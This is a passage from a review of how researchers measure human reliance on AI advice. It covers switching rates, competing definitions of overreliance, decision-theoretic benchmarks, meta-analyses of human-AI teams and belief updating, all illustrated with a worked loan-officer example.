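The first published values of RAIR and RSR look weak by this test. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an older kind of text classifier. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. People who saw only its verdict had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, which add up to 101.5%. They switched on about 30% of disagreements when the classifier was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their first answers either way. The high RSR, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, is therefore weak evidence of that. Among people who also saw which words had influenced the classifier, the gap between the two switching rates was about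 eight points.

The experiment by He and colleagues shows that the cruder measures, agreement and switching, can miss large differences between groups. Its 249 participants solved puzzles in batches of six, and the AI was right on four puzzles in each batch. After the first batch, some participants underestimated how many they had got right, while others estimated correctly. The underestimators and the accurate estimators agreed with the AI about equally often (70% and 69%) and switched about equally often (50% and 53%). But the underestimators had an RSR of 67%, compared with 41% for the accurate estimators, and a final accuracy of 72%, compared with 61%.

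This doesn't show that modest people use advice better. He and colleagues grouped people by comparing their estimated scores with their actual scores on the same puzzles, so anyone who did well by luck was more likely to count as an underestimator. Each person also saw wrong advice on only two puzzles in the batch. RSR can't be calculated for a participant who got both wrong before seeing the advice, so researchers have to either drop that person or fill in a value.

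Even 100 decisions are too few for a precise estimate. The loan officer's RSR of 60% is based on ten loans, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. As AI improves, more decisions are needed. If the AI were wrong on only 2% of loans and the officer was first right on half of those, the bank would need about 1,000 loans to find another ten such loans.

### Why definitions of overreliance diverge

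The officer's overreliance is 70% on the traditional definition, which counts every final decision that matches wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where someone abandons a right answer for wrong advice. The officer did this on four of the ten loans where the officer was right at first and the AI was wrong, so overreliance by their definition is 40%. The definitions differ over the ten other loans, on which the officer and the AI were both wrong from the start. The officer's final decision matched the wrong advice on all ten, but the officer would have made the same mistakes without it.

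A manager who wants to know how many of the AI's errors get past the officer needs the 14 out of 20, while a researcher studying how often bad advice spoils a good decision needs the four out of ten.

The traditional figure depends heavily on whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose a second officer is initially right about all 20 loans that the AI gets wrong, and also gives in to wrong advice 40% of the time. This officer follows wrong advice on eight of the 20 loans, so traditional overreliance is 40%, compared with 70% for the first officer, although both respond to disagreement in the same way. A bank that saw only the 70% might train the first officer to resist the AI's advice, when the officer needs help spotting bad loans.

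A third version, in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review, divides the harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which gives four out of 40, or 10%. (The same appendix swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice.) The underreliance rate also depends on the denominator. It is 15% of all right advice, 40% of the right advice that the officer initially disagreed with, and 30% of all initial disagreements. Rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

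### Three views of appropriate reliance

In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of reliance, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table shows how each view labels each combination and how many of the 100 loans fall into it.

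| First answer | AI | Final answer | Loans | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
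| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

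The traditional measure doesn't use the first column. For a yes-or-no decision, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice both lead to the right answer, so the share of decisions that count as appropriate reliance equals the final accuracy, 74%. An officer could reach 74% by weighing the AI's advice carefully or by making good decisions without ever looking at it.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view, which uses only the 40 disagreements. If a person's first answer already matches the AI's, we can't infer whether they relied on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out. Schemmer and colleagues add that a person who rejects an answer that they and the AI had both given has relied on neither themselves nor the AI. They also set a separate, much stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person with advice does better than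 both the person alone and the AI alone. The loan officer doesn't meet this standard, because the AI alone would have been right on 80 loans.

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dominance view to measure how far technology sways people and whether it does so for better or worse. The officer changed 22 decisions, 18 for the better and four for the worse. Subtracting the harmful changes from the helpful ones and dividing by all changes gives 14/22, or 64%, on a scale from −100% to 100%. The labels can be confusing, because "beneficial overreliance" means correcting a mistake by following good advice.

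The evidence in the review is also narrow. Raees and Papangelis could use only 22 of 729 search results. Twenty of these experiments used novices, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI, whose output the researchers made up or controlled. Thirteen experiments reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR, so at least one reported RAIR without RSR. Most tasks had a fixed right answer and a short list of options. Raees and Papangelis point out that a draft from generative AI may have no single right answer, and that few experiments followed people long enough to see their reliance change.

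### Influence beyond agreement

Two groups of people can agree with an AI equally often even if it influenced only one of them. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this influence in four medical experiments. They report 330 clinicians (though their counts for the separate experiments add up to 314) and about 15,000 decisions. The clinicians read knee MRI scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos, gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and gave a final one. The AI was right 70% to 80% of the time, depending on the experiment, and was simulated in all but the X-ray experiment. The endoscopy experiment supplied 274 clinicians and about 12,000 pairs of answers, so the combined results mostly describe that task.

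Their influence index compares agreement before and after the advice, with an adjustment for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

influence index = adjusted agreement of final answers with the AI − adjusted agreement of first answers with the AI

If approvals and refusals are equally common in the loan example, two people deciding at random would agree half the time. The officer's initial agreement of 60% is a fifth of the way from 50% to 100%, so the adjusted figure is 0.20. The final agreement of 82% becomes 0.64, and the influence index is 0.44.

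| | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 72% |
| Decisions changed after the advice | 6% | 24% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Measured by agreement, reliance on the AI was equal among the radiologists who read the MRI scans and the orthopaedists who read the X-rays, but the orthopaedists changed their minds four times as often. Campagner and colleagues also report odds ratios that compare good and bad responses to disagreement. Converted into the measures above, these imply a RAIR of roughly 14% and an RSR of 98% for the MRI scans, and about 80% and 83% for the X-rays. The radiologists almost never gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, but they also kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

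The real contrast in the influence index is probably smaller than reported. The index for the MRI experiment as a whole is zero, but when Campagner and colleagues split the radiologists by expertise, confidence or skill, every group has a positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18. It is hard to see how the overall index could be zero if every group moved towards the AI. The X-ray result comes from only 84 pairs of answers, from seven orthopaedists who read 12 images each. With so few, the margin of error on an agreement rate of 72% should be almost ten percentage points either way. Yet the paper gives a range of only 74% to 75% for the residents, who were just some of the seven. Its claims of significant differences between small groups therefore deserve little weight. Campagner and colleagues present the experiments mainly as illustrations and warn that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

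A high influence index is not necessarily good, either. Suppose the loan officer had followed the AI on 12 of the 30 loans where only the AI was right and on all ten where only the officer was right. The officer would still have switched 22 times, so the index would still be 0.44, but final accuracy would be 62% instead of 74%.

To separate good influence from bad, Campagner and colleagues propose a measure of appropriate reliance that includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Including these cases makes sense because agreement can make people surer of an answer. An officer who was about to ask for another payslip may not bother once the AI has reached the same conclusion, and RAIR and RSR would not capture that. The new measure counts a case of agreement as appropriate if both are right and the person becomes more confident, or if both are wrong and the person keeps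 the wrong answer but becomes less confident.

But confidence often stays the same. Suppose an officer was certain and right about all 100 loans, and the AI was always right too. The officer would score zero because their confidence could not rise. This may partly explain why Campagner and colleagues found appropriate reliance in only 28% of MRI decisions, which they describe as worse than chance. Their calculation of chance assumes that confidence always rises or falls. Experienced radiologists who were already sure of a diagnosis could easily fall below that benchmark without misusing the AI. Reporting changes in confidence separately would avoid the problem.

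### When asking for a first answer changes the result

The appropriateness and dominance views both depend on a person's first answer, and asking for one may change what the person does next. Someone who has just committed to "decline" has had to think about the case and may want to defend the answer. He and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues used three methods to reduce overreliance, one of which was to make people decide before they saw the AI's advice. A researcher who uses the same step to measure overreliance may therefore find less of it than there would be in ordinary use.

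Wang and colleagues saw something similar in their shopping experiment. When people had already read customer reviews and formed an opinion, an AI summary often didn't change their ratings. The reviews also gave people information about the product, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of committing to an answer. Still, it suggests that a two-step experiment could understate the influence of a tool that puts its summary at the top of the page.

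Many real tools show the AI's advice without first recording the person's own answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes four ways of presenting advice: at once, after a first answer, on request, or after a delay. Only the second guarantees a first answer to compare with the final one. A bank whose software shows the AI's recommendation when the officer opens the file can calculate the agreement fraction and, if it knows the right answers, traditional overreliance and underreliance. It cannot calculate the switch fraction, RAIR or RSR, because these require the officer's first answer.

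Comparing results from the two designs is also risky. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes an experiment in which some people saw advice at once and others answered first. In the trials where advice appeared, those who saw it at once agreed with correct advice more often. But people who answered first had already given the AI's answer on their own in 89% of the cases where it was right. When those cases are included, the people who answered first agreed with the AI more often. Leaving out early agreement removes the cases people find easy, so the answer-first group is measured only on cases where they are mistaken or have a reason to object.

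The bank could get around the problem by hiding the AI's recommendation on a random share of loans. Officers who could not see it would then show what officers decide without it, and nobody would have to answer twice. With the figures from the example, the results would be:

| | Matches the AI when hidden | Matches the AI when shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 50/80 = 62.5% | 68/80 = 85% |
| AI wrong | 10/20 = 50% | 14/20 = 70% |

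Without the advice, officers would miss the right answer on 37.5% of the loans that the AI gets right. Showing them the advice recovers 22.5 of those 37.5 percentage points, so the RAIR is 60%. When the AI is wrong, officers would avoid its mistake 50% of the time without advice and 30% of the time with it, so the RSR is 30/50, or 60%.

This works only for groups, because no officer decides the same loan both ways. It also assumes that seeing the advice never makes people abandon an answer they would have given without it. But in the X-ray experiment, clinicians with low confidence sometimes abandoned a right answer after the AI agreed with it. The bank also needs to know which decisions were right. Otherwise it can compare only the overall agreement, 60% when the advice is hidden and 82% when it is shown. That would establish that the AI changes decisions, but not whether it improves them.

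### Recording delegation as it happens

None of these measures fits the bank's second year well, because an officer who can only veto the AI's decisions gives no first answer and, on most loans, no final answer. When an officer doesn't veto a decision, they may have checked it and agreed, or they may not have checked it at all.

Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what they call enacted delegation traces, the sequence of things a person hands over, inspects and takes back during a task. Software would log three aspects of each trace. Scope is how much of the task the person gives to the AI and how central that part is to the result. Oversight is how the person checks the work afterwards, such as by looking at the evidence, revising the AI's work or trying to reach the answer independently. Recovery of control is whether the person notices a problem, stops or reverses what the AI did,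 and takes over again.

One officer's trace for a day might show that the officer delegated all 200 consumer loans, opened 30 files, compared payslips in 12, and reversed two approvals before the letters went out. Another officer might delegate only the 40 smallest loans and open none of the files. Measured by scope alone, the second officer would look more careful. Chiatti and colleagues argue that the three aspects have to be read together because someone who delegates a lot and steps in quickly may be overseeing the AI better than someone who delegates little and never checks its work.

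They would also record the circumstances, especially time pressure, how competent the person thinks the AI is, and what is at stake. Opening 30 files means something different on a quiet day than on the last day of the month. They suggest asking about trust only occasionally, to avoid interrupting the work.

The proposal came from the limits of their own video study, where choosing to verify the AI's output could mean glancing at one moment of the video or completely reconstructing the answer. The study did record a little behaviour that a trace could include. Twenty-eight participants saw the AI's answer with an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions in the video. All 28 interacted with the diagram, and 16 changed or deleted at least one part. Such actions are easy to log, but an edit doesn't show that the person found a real mistake.

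Chiatti and colleagues suggest a first test in which students answer questions about recorded lessons under time limits. The students could ask the AI to find a passage or draft an answer, but would remain responsible for what they submitted. The researchers would plant errors in some of the AI's work and vary the time limits and rewards.

Nobody has validated the method yet. Chiatti and colleagues have not built the logging system, and they describe scope, oversight and recovery as aspects that researchers still have to turn into measurements. Centrality will be hard to score, since two people could reasonably disagree about whether finding the right passage or writing the answer matters more. Oversight is also hard to measure, because someone who leaves a file open for four minutes could be reading carefully or taking a phone call. An officer who reverses nothing all week may have missed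 every error or had none to find, and researchers would need planted errors or later outcomes to tell which. A convincing validation would show that traces predict who catches the planted errors, and that they do so better than a count of opened files.

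## Comparing reliance with the best achievable decisions

A loan officer can be right to follow the AI and still approve a bad loan. Suppose the officer knows that when they and the AI disagree about salaried applicants, the AI is right 90% of the time. If they disagree about another salaried applicant and nothing in the file suggests an exception, it is sensible to follow the AI. The AI will still be wrong in one of ten such cases, and the standard measures will then count the officer's choice as overreliance, even though nobody could have told from the file that the AI was wrong.

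Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice was correct fails to separate two tasks. The officer has to judge how likely the AI is to be right, and then decide whether that is likely enough to follow it. A count of outcomes can't show which task the officer did badly, or whether the officer did both well and was unlucky.

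The usual definition can also make underreliance look like overreliance. In the example of 100 loans, the officer made 74 right decisions, while always following the AI would have produced 80, which suggests the officer followed the AI too little. But 14 of the officer's 26 errors came from accepting wrong advice and only 12 from rejecting right advice, so under the usual definition overreliance appears to be the bigger problem. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published experiments.

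### The best anyone could have done

The officer disagreed with the AI on 40 cases, switched to its answer on 22 of them, and ended up right on 24. The AI was right on 30 of the 40 and the officer's first answer was right on the other 10, so switching on 22 cases chosen at random would have given 22/40 × 30 + 18/40 × 10 = 21 right answers on average. The officer got three more than that, so the officer could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But always switching would have given 30 right answers, six more than the officer got by choosing when to switch.

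How much better the officer could have done depends on the information in the files. Suppose 30 of the disagreements are about salaried applicants, and the AI is right on 27 of those. The other ten are about self-employed applicants, and the AI is right on only three. If nothing else in the files helps predict when the AI is right, the best policy is to follow the AI on salaried applicants and keep the officer's first answer on self-employed ones. The officer would then get 27 + 7 = 34 of the 40 disagreements right.

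| What the officer does in the 40 disagreements | Right decisions, on average |
|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 10 |
| Follows it on 22 loans chosen at random | 21 |
| Follows it on 22 loans, as in the example | 24 |
| Follows it on the 22 most promising loans | 27.6 |
| Always follows it | 30 |
| Makes the best use of the files | 34 |
| Knows how every loan will turn out | 40 |

A fair comparison sets the officer against the second-to-last row, whereas the standard measures use the last row. Even an officer who made the best use of the files would follow the AI on 13 of the 20 loans it gets wrong, including the ten on which the officer and the AI were both wrong from the start. By the traditional measure, that officer's overreliance would be 65%, only slightly lower than the actual officer's 70%.

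### The framework's definitions

Guo and colleagues turn this comparison into a general method. They imagine a rational decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. The signal is everything the person can see when deciding: the file, both answers and any explanation. The prior is what the decision-maker knows before seeing a particular file, such as how often the person and the AI are each right. The payoff is the value of each decision once the truth is known. In this example, a right decision earns one point and a wrong one earns none.

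| Quantity | Definition | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline (R₀) | Expected payoff from always following whichever adviser is better on average | 80 |
| Rational benchmark (R) | Highest expected payoff from choosing an adviser after seeing each signal | 84 |
| Value of rational complementation (Δ) | R − R₀ | 4 |
| Reliance level (γ) | Probability of choosing the AI's answer, given that the two answers differ | 22/40 = 55% |
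| Appropriate reliance level | The rational decision-maker's γ | 30/40 = 75% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark (Rᵐ) | Highest expected payoff for someone with the person's actual γ | 77.6 |
| Behavioural performance (B) | The person's own expected payoff | 74 |
| Reliance loss | (R − Rᵐ) / Δ | 6.4/4 = 1.6 |
| Discrimination loss | (Rᵐ − B) / Δ | 3.6/4 = 0.9 |

Under these definitions, a person over-relies when γ is above the appropriate level and under-relies when it is below, so this officer under-relies.

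The mis-reliant benchmark separates the two kinds of loss. An officer who may follow the AI on only 22 disagreements does best to follow it on salaried applicants, where it is right 90% of the time. This gives 19.8 correct decisions on average. Keeping the first answer on the other disagreements adds 0.8 correct decisions for the remaining eight salaried applicants and seven for the self-employed, for a total of 27.6. The actual officer made 24 correct decisions, and so lost 3.6 by following the AI on the wrong loans. The officer lost the other 6.4 by following it too rarely.

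The bank could recover most of the loss by persuading the officer to follow the AI more often. If the officer had already been following it on 30 disagreements and still getting only 24 right, the whole loss would be due to poor discrimination, and persuading the officer to follow the AI more often would not address it.

The rational choice can depend on what each error costs as well as on how likely the AI is to be right. Suppose a wrong approval costs the bank $3,000 and a wrong refusal costs $500. The AI recommends approving a loan that the officer wants to decline, and it is 80% likely to be right. Approving has an expected cost of 0.2 × $3,000 = $600 and declining has an expected cost of 0.8 × $500 = $400, so the officer should decline the loan even though the AI is probably right.

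The rational decision-maker can only choose between two existing answers. An officer who notices that both are wrong could in principle do better than the "best achievable" result. The framework also doesn't cover an officer who moves their own estimate part of the way towards the AI's number.

### A reanalysis of an experiment on explanations

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had online participants answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw only the AI's recommended answer. Others also saw an explanation of its top answer, of its top two answers, or of either one or two answers depending on the question.

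People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In the framework's terms, B was above R₀. The explanations made no detectable difference to overall performance. They helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little, since the mis-reliant benchmark was close to the rational benchmark in every group. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust it less would have done little good. Guo and colleagues suggest giving people explanations that show when the AI tends to be right, instead of only how it reached its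 answer.

The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its existence. To calculate the benchmark, a researcher has to know how likely the AI is to be right given each signal, and this can't be estimated from a data set in which no two cases are alike. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound, which assumes that the recorded cases show the true probabilities. When every case is unique, this gives the rational decision-maker the correct answer to each one, which brings back the hindsight they object to. In the loan example, it would raise the rational benchmark from 84 to 90 and the mis-reliant benchmark from 77.6 to 82, so the loss from poor discrimination would appear to be eight decisions instead of 3.6. The researchers also grouped similar signals to get a lower bound, and report that their conclusions held.

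### How far following the AI determines accuracy

The framework needs each person's first answer, which many workplaces don't record. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show what researchers can learn without that answer in a yes-or-no task. They use the AI's accuracy, people's final accuracy, and adherence, their name for the agreement fraction.

The officer's final decisions matched the AI's on 82 loans and differed on 18. Final accuracy could have been as high as 98%, if the AI had been wrong on all 18, or as low as 62%, if it had been right on all 18. Adherence alone therefore doesn't show how good the officer's decisions were.

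For someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, the expected accuracy is:

expected accuracy = adherence × AI accuracy + (1 − adherence) × (1 − AI accuracy)

At 82% adherence and 80% AI accuracy, expected accuracy is 69.2%. The random switching described earlier gives 71% because it never overturns an answer on which the officer and the AI agreed. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, expected accuracy rises with adherence and is highest when the person always follows the AI. People who cannot tell the AI's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones can therefore expect at best to match its accuracy.

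An intervention can improve accuracy in very different ways. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people who follow it half the time are right on 50% of decisions. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of its recommendations, all of them correct. Another makes them follow 90%, and they are wrong to reject the remaining 10%. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%. Judged by accuracy alone, they look equally good, though the first taught people to recognise correct advice and the second mostly made them compliant.

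To beat the AI, people must also follow it more often than a minimum rate, equal to twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 loans, it made only ten mistakes, so an officer who overrules it on more than 20 must be wrong on more than half of those. Adherence therefore has to exceed 80%. People can beat the AI at any higher rate short of 100%, since even a single override helps if it is correct.

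Schoeffer and colleagues describe adherence above the AI's accuracy as over-reliance and adherence below it as under-reliance. By that standard the officer slightly over-relies, with 82% adherence to an AI that is 80% accurate, but by Guo and colleagues' definition the officer under-relies. Matching adherence to accuracy is ideal only for someone who can spot every mistake the AI makes. An officer who made the best use of the files would match the AI on 90 loans and so appear to over-rely even more.

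Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which measures where final accuracy falls between the worst and best possible values at a given adherence. The officer scores (74 − 62)/(98 − 62) = 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula includes the AI's accuracy, although they present the score as independent of it and therefore comparable across studies. The expected score for someone who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones also changes with the AI's accuracy, and is 0.20 in the loan example. They compare two experiments with scores of 0.29 and 0.53, for which the chance scores calculated from the formulas are about 0.33 and 0.43. The first group did slightly worse than chance and the second somewhat better, so the raw scores exaggerate the difference between them.

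Small experiments can produce complementary performance by luck. If an AI is right on seven of ten decisions and a person follows seven of its recommendations at random, the person has an 18% chance of being right more often than the AI. If the AI is right on 60% of 100 decisions and the person follows 95% of its recommendations at random, the chance is 31%.

### Whether people and AI do better together

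*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known synthesis of these experiments, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

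The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One experiment that the analysis included used the same design and equally accurate AI for two of its tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
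| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. A simpler explanation also accounts for part of the pattern. People have little to lose if they follow an AI that is worse than they are only occasionally, when they are unsure, but they give up much of a better AI's advantage if they follow it only occasionally.

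Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built a larger, automated synthesis limited to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) included 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Without eight outlying experiments, the second figure shrinks to −0.20 but remains clearly negative. The confidence interval for the −0.35 estimate overlaps with the 2024 interval, so the larger loss doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI.

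Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measure of the AI working alone. Most of the studies can therefore show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI's performance alone. The synthesis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the systems studied are probably well behind current ones.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Their advantage over people alone was also larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no effect of explanations. These comparisons are exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

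AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. A second AI from a different company checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage. These checks are reassuring about the extracted figures, but they covered too few papers to show how many eligible ones the agents missed.

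### When the AI is far more accurate

Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained only slightly from knowing the participants' answers. The participants did worse than the AI alone, but they had almost no chance to do better than it.

In a yes-or-no task, a person who overrules the AI improves accuracy only if they overturn more wrong answers than correct ones. A more accurate AI gives them fewer wrong answers to catch and more correct ones to overturn by mistake. The table assumes that the officer catches half of the AI's mistakes.

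| AI accuracy | Most the officer can add by catching half | Share of correct answers the officer can overturn before doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5 points | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.5 points | 2.6% |
| 98% | 1 point | 1.0% |

The officer in the example caught 30% of the AI's mistakes and overturned 15% of its correct answers, which reduced accuracy from 80% to 74%. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, the same habits would reduce accuracy to about 84%. As the AI improved, an officer would have to become much more selective about overruling it just to avoid doing more harm.

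Unequal costs make selective rejection easier to justify. If a wrong approval costs $3,000 and a wrong refusal costs $500, overturning an approval saves money on average when the chance that it is wrong is more than one in seven. An officer who catches half the bad approvals of a 98% accurate AI could then overturn up to about 6% of its good ones and still save the bank money, even though accuracy would fall. If both errors cost the same, the limit would be about 1%.

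Medical diagnosis is a current example of a large gap between AI and physician performance. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

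In the test that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the system starts with a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A gatekeeper program supplies information from the full case, or a realistic invented result if the case doesn't contain one. A judge program scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

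Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not with specialist teams or with physicians who were using the system. The scores therefore measure the gap between the AI and a physician, but not how much a physician could add by sometimes overruling the AI, which depends on how often the physician is right when the AI is wrong. With scores of 83% for the AI and 36% for physicians on the same cases, that could happen in anywhere from zero to 17% of cases. If their errors were independent, it would happen in about 6%, and only the AI would be right in another 53%.

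A physician who recognised all of those 6% could raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. But wrongly rejecting the AI's diagnosis in one in nine of the 53% would cancel that gain. The room for improvement may be even smaller, because the cases physicians can solve are probably easier for the AI too. After rejecting a wrong diagnosis, the physician also has to find the right one.

Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the AI system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. If both assess the same patients, the researchers can count how often only the physician was right, which is the most that choosing between the two diagnoses could add to the AI's accuracy. To find out how much of that gain physicians would achieve, the researchers would also have to show some of them the AI's diagnosis and let them overrule it.

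## What makes reliance more or less accurate

A loan officer who follows the AI on the wrong loans may be misjudging the AI's ability or their own. They may also judge both correctly but be unable to spot a bad recommendation. Researchers have tried several remedies, but most have changed how much people rely on AI more than how well they choose when to rely on it.

Like trust, an officer's belief about the AI's accuracy is calibrated when it matches how accurate the AI is on the task. The officer also needs a calibrated belief about their own accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time is worth following for someone who is right 70% of the time, but not for someone who is right 90%. Even with both beliefs calibrated, the officer doesn't know which 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong.

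### How a belief should change with experience

Bayes' rule describes how far new evidence should move a belief. One way to apply it is to treat a belief about accuracy as a count of past successes and failures, some of them imaginary. An officer whose belief is equivalent to 8 successes and 2 failures thinks the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI then gets two loans right and three wrong, the officer adds them to the count:

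new belief = (8 + 2) / (10 + 5) = 10/15 ≈ 0.67

The larger the original count, the less the belief changes. If the count had been equivalent to 80 successes and 20 failures, the same five loans would have lowered the belief only to 0.78.

An officer who is right 70% of the time should delegate before these five loans and stop after them. If the officer's belief moved only half as far, it would end at 0.73, and the officer would keep delegating.

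People do seem to move about half as far as they should, according to Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 US adults work with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time at judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. (Tossing a coin would have beaten it at grammar.)

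Each task had ten questions. Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it. After each choice, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked people how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. They used these replies to calculate how far each belief should move. For example, someone who starts at 80% and expects to move to 82% after a right answer or 73% after a wrong one holds a belief as firm as one based on ten past answers. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as the calculation required. With looser rules for excluding inconsistent answers, the figure was 47% to 49%.

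The benchmark comes from people's own predictions, so they moved about half as far as they had said they would. They may have learned too slowly or overestimated how much one answer would sway them. Random error in their predictions would also push the figure below 100%.

### Expectations from one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry expectations about AI from one task to the next. People who ended one task with a belief ten points higher started the next with a belief about three points higher, before seeing the AI attempt it. But someone who is generally optimistic about AI would give higher estimates on both tasks even if they learned nothing from the first. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the difference shrank from about three points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. That comparison probably understates the carryover, because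 it uses only two observations per person and a person's belief at the start of a task also affects their belief at the end.

The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test, because chance determined whether someone did travel planning after grammar, where the AI was usually wrong, or after the picture questions, where it was usually right. Each ten-point increase in the AI's accuracy on the previous task raised the starting belief on the next by about 0.9 points, so the full difference between 30% and 90% raised it by about five points. Experience with one task seems to affect expectations about another, but only slightly.

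Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in considering it irrational to carry over any impression of an AI from one task to another. When one system does both tasks, its success at one is some evidence of how well it will do the other, and participants couldn't know that the experimenters had set each accuracy separately. A bank has more reason to worry about an officer who sees the AI write excellent letters and concludes that it must also be excellent at judging credit.

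Starting beliefs also varied with personality, and were about eight points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation.

### From beliefs to delegation

People delegated more when they believed in the AI and less when they believed in themselves. Ten more points of belief in the AI raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. (The paper's introduction says that self-confidence made no difference once beliefs were taken into account, but its results show that it did.)

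These effects are gradual. If someone who delegates half the time raised their belief in the AI from 50% to 90%, they would delegate only about 68% of the time. A person who cared only about getting the answer right would always delegate when the AI seemed better and never when it seemed worse. Some of the gradualness may come from imprecise ratings, since few people can say whether they are 60% or 70% confident.

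Confidence can also keep people from taking advice they need. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each one-point increase in people's confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, lowered their odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so this effect was not merely due to confident people being correct more often.

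### People who overrate their competence

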